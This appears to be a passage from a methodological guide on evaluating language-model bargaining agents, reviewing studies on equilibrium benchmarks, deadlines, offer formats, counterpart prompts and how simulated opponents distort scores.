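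Every person played against the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so these results may not hold against other opponents. The stakes were also low. In one version, the players divided a nominal $10,000, but the average bonus was 15 cents. In a quiz after the game, 22.7% of the bargaining players got the inflation rate wrong. The researchers sensibly removed them, but many people had lost track of the one number that the theory depends on.

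### Whether equilibrium is a fair yardstick

The equilibrium demand is the best choice for Ana only if Ben also plays the equilibrium. If Ben rejects anything below half on principle, Ana wastes a round by asking for $71. An evaluator who wants to grade agents by their distance from equilibrium should first check whether the agents' opponents play close to it.

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between language-model agents and Rubinstein's bargaining model. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra played a buyer and a seller who knew each other's limits. In Rubinstein's model, the seller's share of the surplus depends only on the discount factors. The agents' split stayed roughly constant as the seller's cost changed, which Deng and colleagues count as a match. But agents that split the surplus the same way by default would also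 pass this test, and Deng and colleagues never gave the agents discount factors. They inferred them from the prices. A change to the prompt gave better evidence: when it described an agent as busy and keen to close quickly, prices shifted and the inferred discount factor fell, as it should for an impatient player.

Liang and Xu ran a stricter test, with explicit discount factors that both agents knew. A seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. In the baseline experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played against themselves 15 times in 16 conditions, or 2,160 negotiations in all.

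In equilibrium, a buyer who moves first makes an offer that reveals the level of demand, and the seller accepts it. A seller who moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer. Equilibrium play takes 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. They captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting but only 66.2% after it, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. This is partly because sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither type of buyer.

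Counting the delay also changes which model looks best. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting, but it was the slowest model, and after discounting it came last with 50.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, came first with 79.3%.

The more patient model got a larger share of the surplus, as theory predicts, but the effect was smaller than predicted. With a discount factor of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. With the discount factors swapped, the buyer got 70.9%, compared with a predicted share of about 91%. The swap therefore raised the buyer's share by 31 percentage points instead of the predicted 78. Moving first hardly mattered, since buyers got 54.1% when they moved first and 52.8% when they moved second.

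The ten-round limit can't explain these gaps, because it changes Rubinstein's shares by less than a percentage point when one side is so much less patient than the other. The limit matters much more when both players are patient. If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer should get 53% without a deadline and 34% with ten rounds, so the benchmark should use the same deadline as the game.

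Liang and Xu report that the four factors in their analysis together explain only 15% of the variation in the split, and that patience accounts for 90% of that explained part. Much of the other 85% may come from differences between individual models, which the analysis represents only by three levels of capability.

Other opponents also respond to patience less than the theory predicts. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, estimated what AI opponents would accept in a 2026 competition built on *GLEE*. An opponent with a discount factor of 0.8 had an even chance of accepting about 28% of the pot, and a perfectly patient one about 52%. For these two opponents, Rubinstein's formula for a game without a deadline gives 17% and 100%. In Srivastava and Aqlan's replays of their games, an agent that followed only the equilibrium scored far worse than their usual agent,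 which also considered how people and models had played before.

The effect has the same direction among people. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* cites an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid lower prices.

A model that departs from equilibrium may still be able to calculate it, but have good reason to expect an opponent who won't play it. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave several models strategic problems with known solutions. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did well enough that the researchers then used them to solve new games.

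Equilibrium is therefore a reasonable check on whether an agent responds to patience in the right direction, but a poor measure of how well it bargained. An agent that offers half to an opponent who insists on half is playing well, even though its offer is far from equilibrium. Some mistakes can be identified without a theory of the opponent, such as signing a contract that loses the agent money. Liang and Xu's prompts told agents not to do this, but their weakest tier of models still produced a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest.

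Their results with newer models also support *GLEE*'s finding about opponents. Qwen3-Max was a weak seller, keeping only 27% of the surplus against the strongest OpenAI and Google models. Its games against itself make it look like a strong buyer instead, because the buyer took 91%. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself, but against the other two models it took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

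A discount factor in a prompt is only an instruction, and it may be quite different from the one used to calculate payoffs. Liang and Xu calculated payoffs with a factor of 0.9 but gave the buyer prompts that stated 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. Five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers when the prompt understated their patience, although in theory a less patient buyer should get a worse deal. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts, negotiations between equally patient agents grew from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, while efficiency before discounting hardly changed.

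### Limits in rounds and limits in seconds

Real negotiations often end at a set time instead of after a set number of offers. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) compared the two kinds of limit in a negotiation over the terms of a job offer, such as salary and start date. With the message limit, the agents could exchange five to nine messages. With the time limit, they had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and the software deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute.

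Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in at least 98% of games under every message limit. When they had a time limit instead and were told about it only at the start, they reached a deal in 4% of games. The rate rose to 32% when each message included the number of seconds left. The agents had time for enough messages to agree, since games with only the initial notice averaged 6.7 messages and five messages had been enough for 99% of pairs.

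A repeated reminder to act urgently, with no numbers, worked even better than the countdown. The model could evidently respond to time pressure when reminded of it. Telling the agents to estimate the remaining time themselves raised the deal rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7% but lowered that of GPT-5-mini from 16.3% to 14.3%.

A clock also penalises models that think for a long time. GPT-5 averaged only about 2.5 messages per negotiation and reached a deal in 1% of games without the countdown and 3.3% with it. GPT-4.1, which does no separate reasoning, reached a deal in 44.7% and 72.0% respectively. A message limit is better for measuring bargaining skill. A clock makes sense if the agent will have to negotiate live, but the evaluator should also report the number of messages so that readers can tell whether an agent failed to reach deals because it was slow or because it refused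 to compromise.

### Offers, talk and language

The designer also has to decide which words commit a player. Unlike the books, hats and balls game, many newer games separate offers from conversation. In *GLEE* and the job negotiation, an agent fills in a structured offer that the other side can accept, and may attach a message that commits nobody. Economists call such messages cheap talk. If an agent writes that it will never go below $60 but enters $50 in the offer field, only the $50 counts.

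Structured offers can still be ambiguous. Liang and Xu's agents sent messages alongside formal offers, and GPT-4o-mini then extracted the final terms from the conversation. In a check of 300 negotiations, a second model's results always matched on whether there was a deal and differed on the payment once. In that case, an agent had entered the price per unit instead of the total, which for an order of 40 units makes the payment 40 times too small. Liang and Xu searched all the negotiations, found only four such contracts, and corrected them.

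Deng and colleagues required each message to be an offer, a counteroffer, an acceptance, a rejection or an end to the conversation, with no free text. A program can read these messages easily, but the format lets a player reject an offer without making another. In one sample conversation, the buyer rejected the seller's offer of $2,000 without naming a price, so the seller made the next offer too. In Rubinstein's game, whoever refuses an offer always makes the next one. A designer who wants to compare results with Rubinstein's formula should require a counteroffer with every rejection.

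Removing free text usually changes the average result only a little. In the house sale from *LLM Rationalis?*, people's median price was the same with and without conversation, and none of the four models' medians moved by more than $500. When Liang and Xu repeated their 2,160 negotiations with numbers only, the share that ended in a deal fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and efficiency before discounting fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. Some individual models changed more. When GPT-5-mini played itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Two Gemini models shifted in favour of the seller, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change. A comparison between two models may therefore depend on whether the game allows free text.

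How agents bargain may also depend on the language they use. *The Language of Bargaining* tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small Claude models in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. The rules stayed in English, and one added line told the agents to speak and bargain only in the chosen language. In a game about splitting a fixed amount, the acceptance rate was 93.1% in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The rate in Hindi, 88.3%, did not differ significantly from the rate in English. First offers to the other player averaged 43 out of 100 in English and 38 in Punjabi. But the first player's average payoff did not differ significantly between English and any other language.

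In the price negotiation, the language had no significant effect on how the players divided the surplus. In the exchange game from NegotiationArena, agents traded about 16 units in English and nearly 19 in the other languages. The paper calls the extra trading richer exploration, but trades create no value under the game's scoring rule.

The English games also lacked the added line about language, so some of the differences may come from the instruction itself. The main differences in the splitting game remained after the researchers reworded the line and also wrote it in each language's own script. They did not report a version that told the agents to bargain only in English, which would have separated the effect of the language from the effect of the instruction.

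## Setting up a stronger language model as the counterpart

With the game designed, the evaluator still needs somebody or something to play the other side. There are five common choices:

| Counterpart | Cost | Realism | Repeatability | What a good score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | Almost nothing | Low, with little or no real conversation | Exact | The agent bargains well against that rule |
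| Copy of the agent | Running the agent twice | As fluent as the agent, with the same habits | Good if the evaluator keeps the model | The two copies reach deals and find trades |
| One fixed language model | Usually cents per game | Fluent, with habits of its own | Good while that version is available | The agent bargains well against that model |
| Panel of language models | The same, for each model | More varied | Lost if any one model disappears | The agent copes with several opponents |
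| People | Highest, including recruitment | Highest, though the stakes are often tiny | Low | The agent bargains well with people like those recruited |

Many studies use a language model as the counterpart that is, or is meant to be, stronger than the evaluated agent. A strong model can converse about almost anything and can play thousands of games. It also breaks the rules less often, which matters because the counterpart's blunders raise the agent's score.

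*Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023) reports such blunders from games in which models haggled over the price of a balloon. As the seller, Cohere's Command model refused $10 and then said it would accept $8. As the buyer, it offered $17 after the seller had agreed to $15. An agent could do very well against this counterpart without any skill.

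Language models are usually cheaper than people, but not always. Fu and colleagues spent about $120 to run 500 negotiations with GPT-4, or 24 cents each, and about $10 with GPT-3.5, or 2 cents each. Lewis and colleagues paid people 15 to 20 cents a dialogue in 2017, so GPT-4 was no cheaper, though using it avoided the work of recruiting people and pairing them up.

### Role, private values and goal

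The counterpart's instruction should begin with its role and its private values. Suppose the evaluated agent plays Ana and a stronger model plays Ben, with the same disagreement payoffs as before: $10 for Ana and $30 for Ben. Ben's instruction could read:

> You are Ben. You and Ana are dividing $100. You take turns proposing a split, starting with Ana. If there is no deal after nine proposals, you receive $30 and Ana receives a different amount. Neither of you knows the other's amount. Your goal is to end the game with as many dollars as possible. On each turn, write Ana a message of at most 60 words. Then write one last line: either ACCEPT, or PROPOSE and the number of dollars you want to keep. A new proposal rejects the previous one. After the ninth proposal, write ACCEPT or REJECT.

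Small changes to the one-line goal can change the correct move. Suppose Ana makes the ninth and last proposal. The table shows how Ben should respond if he follows each wording literally, which a real model may not do.

| Ben's goal | Ana offers Ben $20 | Ana offers Ben $35 |
|---|---|---|
| End with as many dollars as possible | Reject, because no deal pays $30 | Accept |
| Maximise your share | Unclear, because 20% of the pot is a larger share than nothing | Accept |
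| Be reasonable | Reject | Unclear, because $35 beats no deal but Ana would keep $65 |
| Get more money than Ana | Reject | Reject |

Adding "be reasonable" harms the measurement most. If Ben refuses $35, the evaluator can't tell whether he made a mistake or found the split unfair. His real reservation value is now unknown instead of $30, so the evaluator can't calculate how much Ana could have won. "Maximise your share" causes a smaller problem, which the evaluator can fix by stating the goal in dollars. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) uses clear wording in a one-dollar game, where each player's goal is to "maximize the amount of money you receive".

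The sample instructions in *GLEE*, by Shapira and colleagues, explain the rules and the inflation but state no goal. In *ARIA*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused the game and added the goal to "achieve more money than" the other player. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, by having it play against itself. They tested it against three much larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, in 48 versions of the rules with 25 repeats each. When the players split money, the small model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 30% to 59% over three rounds of training.

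A player won by getting a higher payoff than the opponent after discounting. Neither player won if two equally patient players split evenly or if they failed to agree, so a win rate of 30% doesn't mean that GPT-4o won the other 70%.

The goal also rewards stalling. In one sample game from the paper, $100 lost 20% of its value each round for GPT-4o but kept its full value for the trained agent. In the sixth round, they agreed on $58 for the agent and $42 for GPT-4o, which was worth only $13.76 by then. The agent would still have won with $25, because the other $75 would have been worth $24.58 to GPT-4o. But if it had taken $49 in the first round, it would have lost, 49 to 51. The win rates therefore don't show whether training helped the agent earn more money.

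Yang and colleagues had a good way of making the reservation value concrete in price negotiations. Each player could walk away at any time and trade with a third person, John, at exactly the player's own valuation. Their printed template for the buyer, Bob, contains the sentence "Bob will offer you a price", which should refer to Alice, the seller. The sample game uses the right name, so the mistake may exist only in the appendix, but it's worth reading a few finished prompts before running thousands of games.

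### The two-dollar game

Secret instructions can also combine a goal, a limit and a personality. Rowe's *The Two Dollar Game* describes an exercise that opens a negotiation course at MIT. Students pair up to divide $2, and each has a secret instruction that pushes them away from an even split. They play three times and learn only before the last round that they will face the same partner again.

In MIT's *The $2 Bargaining Simulation*, one instruction is to get at least 80 cents to pay for a phone call to a worried family. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used almost the same words in *Breaking the Impasse* when they tested small Qwen models they had trained through self-play. Their version of the game comes from TextArena, a collection of text games for language models, and lasts up to ten rounds.

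Under the instruction, a deal for at least 80 cents is a victory. But Wang and colleagues describe the winner as the player with the higher payoff. A player who accepts 80 cents therefore follows the instruction but loses the game, $1.20 to $0.80. The system prompt also tells the agent that it is playing a zero-sum game (one in which any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other) and must win. An agent that rejects 90 cents could be bargaining badly or following the scoring rule, and a reader can't tell which from the transcript alone.

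Some pairs of secret instructions leave no possible deal. MIT's *$2 Bargaining Secret Instructions* lists four pairs of target amounts. Two pairs fit within $2 (50 cents each, and $1.30 with 50 cents), and two exceed it (80 cents with $1.30, and $1.40 each). Rowe includes the impossible pairs to teach students about bargaining ranges. They are also useful in an evaluation, but the evaluator has to report them separately, because neither player can win if both hold out for their targets, which lowers the highest win rate any agent could reach.

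Other instructions give the player a persona. Rowe's *The $2 Bargaining Simulation* casts one player as a "battle-ax" with a reputation for getting every penny out of competitors. Other instructions on MIT's list tell players to say as little as possible, or warn them that the other side is untrustworthy. This variety helps students discover how they negotiate by instinct, which is one purpose of the exercise. But in an evaluation, an agent that happens to face more battle-axes will look worse than it is.

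A simulated counterpart doesn't need a persona. If the evaluator adds personas for variety, every agent should face the same mix of them. Rowe points out that strategy and style are separate, since a negotiator can be both very competitive and very charming. A persona should therefore set only the tone, not the goal. Tone may still affect the result, so the evaluator should also run some games without a persona.

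### What the counterpart sees and how it moves

The counterpart needs the rules, its own values, and every message and offer so far, but it should not see the agent's private reasoning. That reasoning can easily leak when a model writes it in the same reply as its message, because the software has to remove it before passing the reply on. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* deliberately shows each player the other's one-sentence explanation of its demand after each of five rounds. In a game with hidden reservation values, such an explanation could reveal them.

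The counterpart should also start each game with no memory of the last one, unless the study is about repeated dealings. Fu and colleagues cleared the counterpart's history after every game, so the agent, which kept its own history and received advice, could improve against an opponent that stayed the same.

The last line of Ben's instruction sets a fixed format so that a program can read his move. In the two-dollar game, players write their arguments first and then a bracketed action, and the software ignores anything after it. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) requires the amount in double square brackets in a game where one player alone divides $100. Its instruction includes a worked example in which the player keeps $60 and gives away $40. The example makes the format clearer but may bias offers towards 60–40. Changing the example's amounts from game to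 game would show whether it does.

A program should then check whether the move is legal and calculate the payoffs. In the $100 split, it must reject an offer of $120, an acceptance when there is no offer to accept, and a tenth proposal. The evaluator also has to decide in advance what happens after an illegal move. One sensible rule is to ask the model once more, cancel the game if the second move is also illegal, and report how many cancellations each side caused. If a cancelled game counted as a win for the other side, an agent could gain from the counterpart leaving out a bracket. During training, Wang and colleagues penalized format errors more heavily than losses, with rewards of −1.5 and −1.

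Fu and colleagues set no fixed format for moves, so they used another language model to decide when a game was over. This moderator, also GPT-3.5, read the last four rounds of conversation and classified the negotiation as ongoing, a deal or no deal. It was worse at recognising failed negotiations than successful ones. They kept adding its mistakes to its prompt as corrected examples until it was right about 90% of the time. An error rate near 10% is too high for comparing deal rates that differ by only a few points, and having players accept an offer with a fixed line such as ACCEPT avoids the problem.

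Yu, Lee and Feng (2026), in *STRETCH the Boundaries*, relied even more on a language model, using GPT-4o-mini as both the seller and the judge. They trained two small open models as buyers, using item listings from Craigslist, the classified-ads site. The judge gave a deal 1 if the buyer had strictly met its secret instructions and 0 otherwise. By the end of training, the buyer built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct closed deals in 79% of negotiations, up from 33%, and the average price had fallen from 83% to 61% of the initial price.

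The trained model also wrote the buyer's secret instructions, which became more elaborate as training went on. One late example, which Yu and colleagues present as a sign of progress, gives the buyer an absolute limit of $110 but then tells it to offer $115 if the seller refuses $100. The buyer can't follow both instructions, and a judge can only guess which one counts. A program could have caught the contradiction if the limit had been stored as a number in the software. A judge is still useful for conditions that a program can't easily check, such as whether the seller agreed to free delivery.

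Using GPT-4o-mini as both seller and judge has another drawback. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer may have adapted partly to that model's behaviour and preferences, so the gains may not carry over to other sellers. They call for tests with people or other simulators. Their appendix includes the instructions for the buyer and the judge but not for the seller, although the seller's limits and goal affect every price.

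### Randomness and model versions

The write-up should also include the temperature and the number of games. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, a model tends to play the same game over and over, so an evaluator learns little more from 500 games than from one. Fu and colleagues used the default settings, with a temperature of 1.0 for the GPT and Claude models, and averaged over 500 games.

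In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used 1.0. In each run, they had agents play 50 games against each of three models, and they swapped who moved first. Fifty games give only a rough estimate of a win rate. If an agent's true win rate against one opponent is 32%, about a third of such samples will miss it by more than six or seven percentage points.

Playing more games won't remove the effect of the instruction's wording. Xie and colleagues gave six models five nearly identical prompts for a simple poker game and report that small changes in wording can alter the models' ranking. They didn't test a bargaining game, but there is no obvious reason to expect bargaining to be less sensitive to wording. Testing two or three versions of the counterpart's instruction is enough to reveal a result that depends on one phrase.

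The evaluator should also record the exact version of the model, since a provider can change which model runs under a general name. Yang and colleagues gave dated versions for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Wang and colleagues did so for GPT-5.1. Even a dated version becomes unavailable when the provider retires it, so a study that has to be repeatable for years needs at least one open model whose files the researchers can keep.

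### Checking that the counterpart is stronger

Fu and colleagues paired every agent with GPT-3.5, which they called a mid-level model, so some agents, including GPT-4, faced a weaker counterpart. They wanted to test whether an agent could improve with advice. After each game, a critic (another copy of the agent's model) read the conversation and gave the agent three suggestions for the next one. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10, which kept prices within that range, but the game didn't test how well agents chose an opening offer.

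With advice from the critic, GPT-4 as a buyer paid about $3 less on average, a large change in a $10 range. Sellers also got better prices, but over repeated games they closed fewer deals. The critic's reading of the conversation may not have mattered much. Three suggestions drawn at random from a list of ten, written in advance by the researchers, raised sellers' prices about as much:

| Seller | Average price before advice | After random human advice | After the critic's advice |
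|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $16.26 | $16.83 | $17.03 |
| Claude Instant 1.0 | $14.74 | $16.33 | $15.98 |
| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.89 | $16.98 |

Before receiving any advice, Claude 1.3 sold the balloon for less than GPT-3.5 did, although Fu and colleagues considered Claude 1.3 the stronger model overall. A model's general ability therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it bargains.

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play against itself and collect written lessons about strategy, without changing the model. In the two-dollar game, these lessons raised its win rate against the panel from 32% to 52%. When two members of the panel were given the same lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's win rate in the game rose by 35 percentage points and Grok 4 Fast's by 23. Both models had been playing well below their ability, so they had been easier to beat than one would expect from their names.

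Wang and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a counterpart, along with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and the much more capable GPT-5.1. Their trained agent with 4 billion parameters won 36.6% of two-dollar games against Gemini 2.5, 32.4% against Gemini 2.0 and 33.2% against GPT-5.1. The agent played 768 games against each opponent, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. A more capable counterpart did not make the game noticeably harder, possibly because the secret instructions determine the outcome of many games before anyone makes an offer.

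Before calling a counterpart stronger, the evaluator should have it play against the evaluated agent and a few other models in the same game, with both sides taking each role and each set of private values equally often. If the counterpart doesn't earn more than the agent under the same conditions, it may still be a useful opponent, but beating it doesn't show unusual skill.

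## How a language-model counterpart distorts the result

Even a counterpart with clear instructions can change the score for reasons unrelated to the evaluated agent's skill. Five problems are common, and an evaluator can look for each of them in the logs:

| Problem | Sign in the logs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends on the pairing | The agent plays much the same way in every game, but its payoff changes with the counterpart | Play every agent against several counterparts, in both roles |
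| The counterpart gives in too easily | It improves its offer after the agent has repeated or worsened its own | Let a stubborn script play in the agent's place |
| Another simulating model gives another score | Opening offers and deal rates differ between counterparts | Repeat the test with models from other developers |
| The counterpart is more uniform and cooperative than people | Similar openings, long polite messages, few angry exits | Have people play a smaller set of the games |
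| The counterpart breaks its limit, reveals it or miscalculates | Deals beyond the limit, or messages that mention it | Have a program compare every deal and message with the private values |

### One score for two models

The agent's payoff depends on both players, so it helps to know how much each one affects it. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) measured each side's influence with a simple game in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*. A requester tries to raise money for people in need, and a holder has $100 that it may give away or keep. Fifteen agents played 1,049 games, and each agent played every other agent in both roles.

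The holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variation in the amount given, and the requester's identity for 2%. Average gifts differed by $84 between the most and least generous holders, but by only $25 between the most and least successful requesters. Changing the appeal made little difference. Requesters raised an average of $19.80 when asking on behalf of one person and $22.02 when asking on behalf of a group, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

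A few unusual agents account for part of the 47%. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two others, which Sadab and colleagues had trained further on persuasive dialogues, gave away a lot. Without those agents, the shares were 22% for the holder and 4% for the requester. About half of the variation in the full tournament did not come from the identity of either agent. The same two agents often got different results when they played again, so a handful of games per pairing is not enough.

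The game is only partly like bargaining. The requester has nothing to offer in return, and the holder keeps the whole $100 if it refuses, so there is no surplus to divide. A holder that cares only about money should reject every request. This makes the game closer to a price negotiation with no acceptable price than to a split of $100. Every holder also had instructions to prioritise keeping the money, and Sadab and colleagues acknowledge that some of the holder's influence may come from how strictly each model follows them. In a real bargaining game, both sides lose something if they fail to agree, so their influence would probably be more even.

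The result can still depend much more on one side than the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models negotiated the prices of cars, electronics and homes. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, but when it was the buyer, the discount differed by 14.9 points between sellers. The buyers probably did about equally well because GPT-3.5, the weakest seller in the study, gave large discounts to everyone. An evaluator who tested buyers only against GPT-3.5 might instead conclude that all nine models were about equally good buyers.

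An opponent that never gives anything hides differences too. In a further experiment, Sadab and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on transcripts of successful requesters, and another copy on transcripts of holders who had given nothing. They then played the trained and untrained versions against each other. The table shows the average share of the money that the holder gave away:

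| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained requester | 99.0% | 2.1% |

Training seems to have improved the requester by 8 points or by 2, depending on the holder. Against two other small models, it raised the requester's share by 24 points, from 43.6% to 68.0%. To compare agents, an evaluator needs counterparts that concede only some of the time.

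Sadab and colleagues also found a quick way to identify the most and least generous holders. Holders that more often refused the first request gave away less overall, with a rank correlation of −0.73. Twenty first turns per model ranked the holders about as well as forty. The test can mislead when a holder's first gifts are small. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of first requests but gave away just 10.8% of its money. A similar test for bargaining would send each possible counterpart the same opening offer and record the replies, but Sadab and colleagues tested the idea only in their own game.

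### Concessions that people might not make

Some tactics work on models but fail with people, such as the repeated demands made by the agents that Lewis and colleagues trained. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) describes an odder case, in the sale of a bicycle that cost the seller $300. GPT-4o-mini, the buyer, offered $350, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the seller, asked for $375. The buyer then lowered its offer to $340, and the two still reached a deal. The printed dialogue stops before the final price.

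Oh and colleagues argue that a person in the buyer's position would normally have offered more than $350, and that a human seller might have stopped negotiating. It may have been reasonable for the seller to continue, since $340 was $40 above its cost and it had no other buyer. But a person might have refused out of annoyance, or to discourage the tactic.

The buyer may not have intended a tactic. In its private reasoning, it put $375 above its budget, although buyers in this game could pay up to $400 for a bicycle, so it had apparently lost track of its limit. An evaluator who saw only the price might have credited it with hard bargaining. Oh and colleagues write that small models make such moves frequently, but they give no count and did not have people play the same game. The dialogue therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

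One possible cause is that developers train models to be helpful and agreeable. Sadab and colleagues showed that training can make a model give in far more readily. They trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant persuades somebody and almost never declines a request. The share of its money that the model gave away as a holder rose from 12.4% to 83.5%, under the same instructions and against the same opponents. The lack of refusals is a plausible but unproven cause, because Sadab and colleagues did not train a version on dialogues that included them. Still, a model adapted for sales or fundraising would be a risky choice of counterpart.

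To find easy concessions in the logs, an evaluator can start with the concession rate in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. For a buyer, it is

(new offer − old offer) / (buyer's limit − old offer)

A buyer with a limit of $100 who raises an offer from $60 to $80 has given up half of the remaining room, so the rate is 0.5. Among the five models in that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average rate as a buyer, 0.67, and got the smallest share of the surplus, 24.3%. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate, 0.47, and got the largest share, 47.2%.

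A model that concedes quickly can still bargain well. As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model but got the largest share, because its opening price was about three times its cost. A more informative measure than the concession rate is how often the counterpart improves its offer immediately after the agent has repeated or worsened its own.

A script can test the same thing directly, for example by demanding $65 for Ana on every turn of the $100 split, whatever Ben writes. If the script earns as much as the evaluated agent, the agent's score is not evidence of bargaining skill.

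### A different simulator, a different score

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, changed the simulating model and nothing else. Their tasks come from customer service, not bargaining. In the retail part of a benchmark called τ-bench, a simulated customer asks an agent to change an order or return goods, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes and gave the customer the necessary information. GPT-4o was the agent throughout, on 115 tasks with three runs each:

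| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The two Claude models differ by almost 9 points. Repeated runs with the same Claude model varied by about 3.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it could explain the smaller differences in the table. Sonnet 4.5 may have played the customer better, or it may have seen the tasks in its training data. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

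A customer in these tasks wants the agent to succeed, so the model simulating the customer affects the result mainly by how well it explains the request and follows its instructions. A bargaining counterpart also decides how much to concede, so the choice of model should matter more in bargaining, and the available results fit this. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 as a buyer got an average discount of 6.1% from a copy of itself and 17.4% from GPT-3.5. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, o3 as a buyer got 32.3% of the surplus against a copy of itself and 61.8% against DeepSeek-V3.

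The counterpart can also change how the agents rank. Oh and colleagues scored buyers on the price and on how closely the purchase matched what they wanted, with zero for a failed negotiation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was clearly the worst buyer when five models played one another, but it rose to third when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only seller. GPT-3.5 fell from second to last, although its lead over the next two models had been tiny.

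Flash rose partly because its deal rate increased from 69.6% to 97.3%. Sharing a developer with the seller may have helped, since four of the five models generally reached more deals within their own family. But OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also reached more deals against the same seller, going from 79.0% to 98.2%, so a shared developer can't be the whole explanation. If a test uses counterparts from several developers and reports the results against each one, readers can see whether an agent's rank depends on a single opponent.

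### More uniform and cooperative than people

Agreement between several simulators still doesn't show that they behave like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The people and the simulators played customers, with the same instructions and the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

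The messages differed in several ways. Here is how GPT-4o compared with people:

| Share of customer messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| were short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| were polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| expressed uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switched to a new approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, and they blamed the agent less when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues used word lists and text patterns to classify the messages, so the percentages are approximate.

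More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Prompting didn't easily solve the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people had the opposite effect, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism, so a lower score does not prove that a test is more realistic.

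These conversational habits probably carry over to bargaining, because the same models would write the messages. A counterpart that readily explains its needs makes its reservation value easier to guess. One whose messages never turn angry won't end the negotiation over an insulting offer. The 14-point difference in success does not apply to bargaining, because the customers were not competing with the agent for money. In some bargaining games, people may even be easier opponents than models. In *GLEE*, people who moved second earned less than any of the models did in that role.

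No single correction would make simulated scores match human ones. Seshadri and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with participants in the United States. It succeeded with them 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. The simulated scores were therefore too low on the first set of tasks and too high on the second. Some of the first gap would appear even with perfect simulators, because an agent can fail five times in a row by chance. GPT-4o also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A uniform simulator can't reproduce such differences between groups.

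Playing five hundred games against one model can give a very precise estimate of how an agent does against that model, but the margin of error doesn't account for differences between human opponents.

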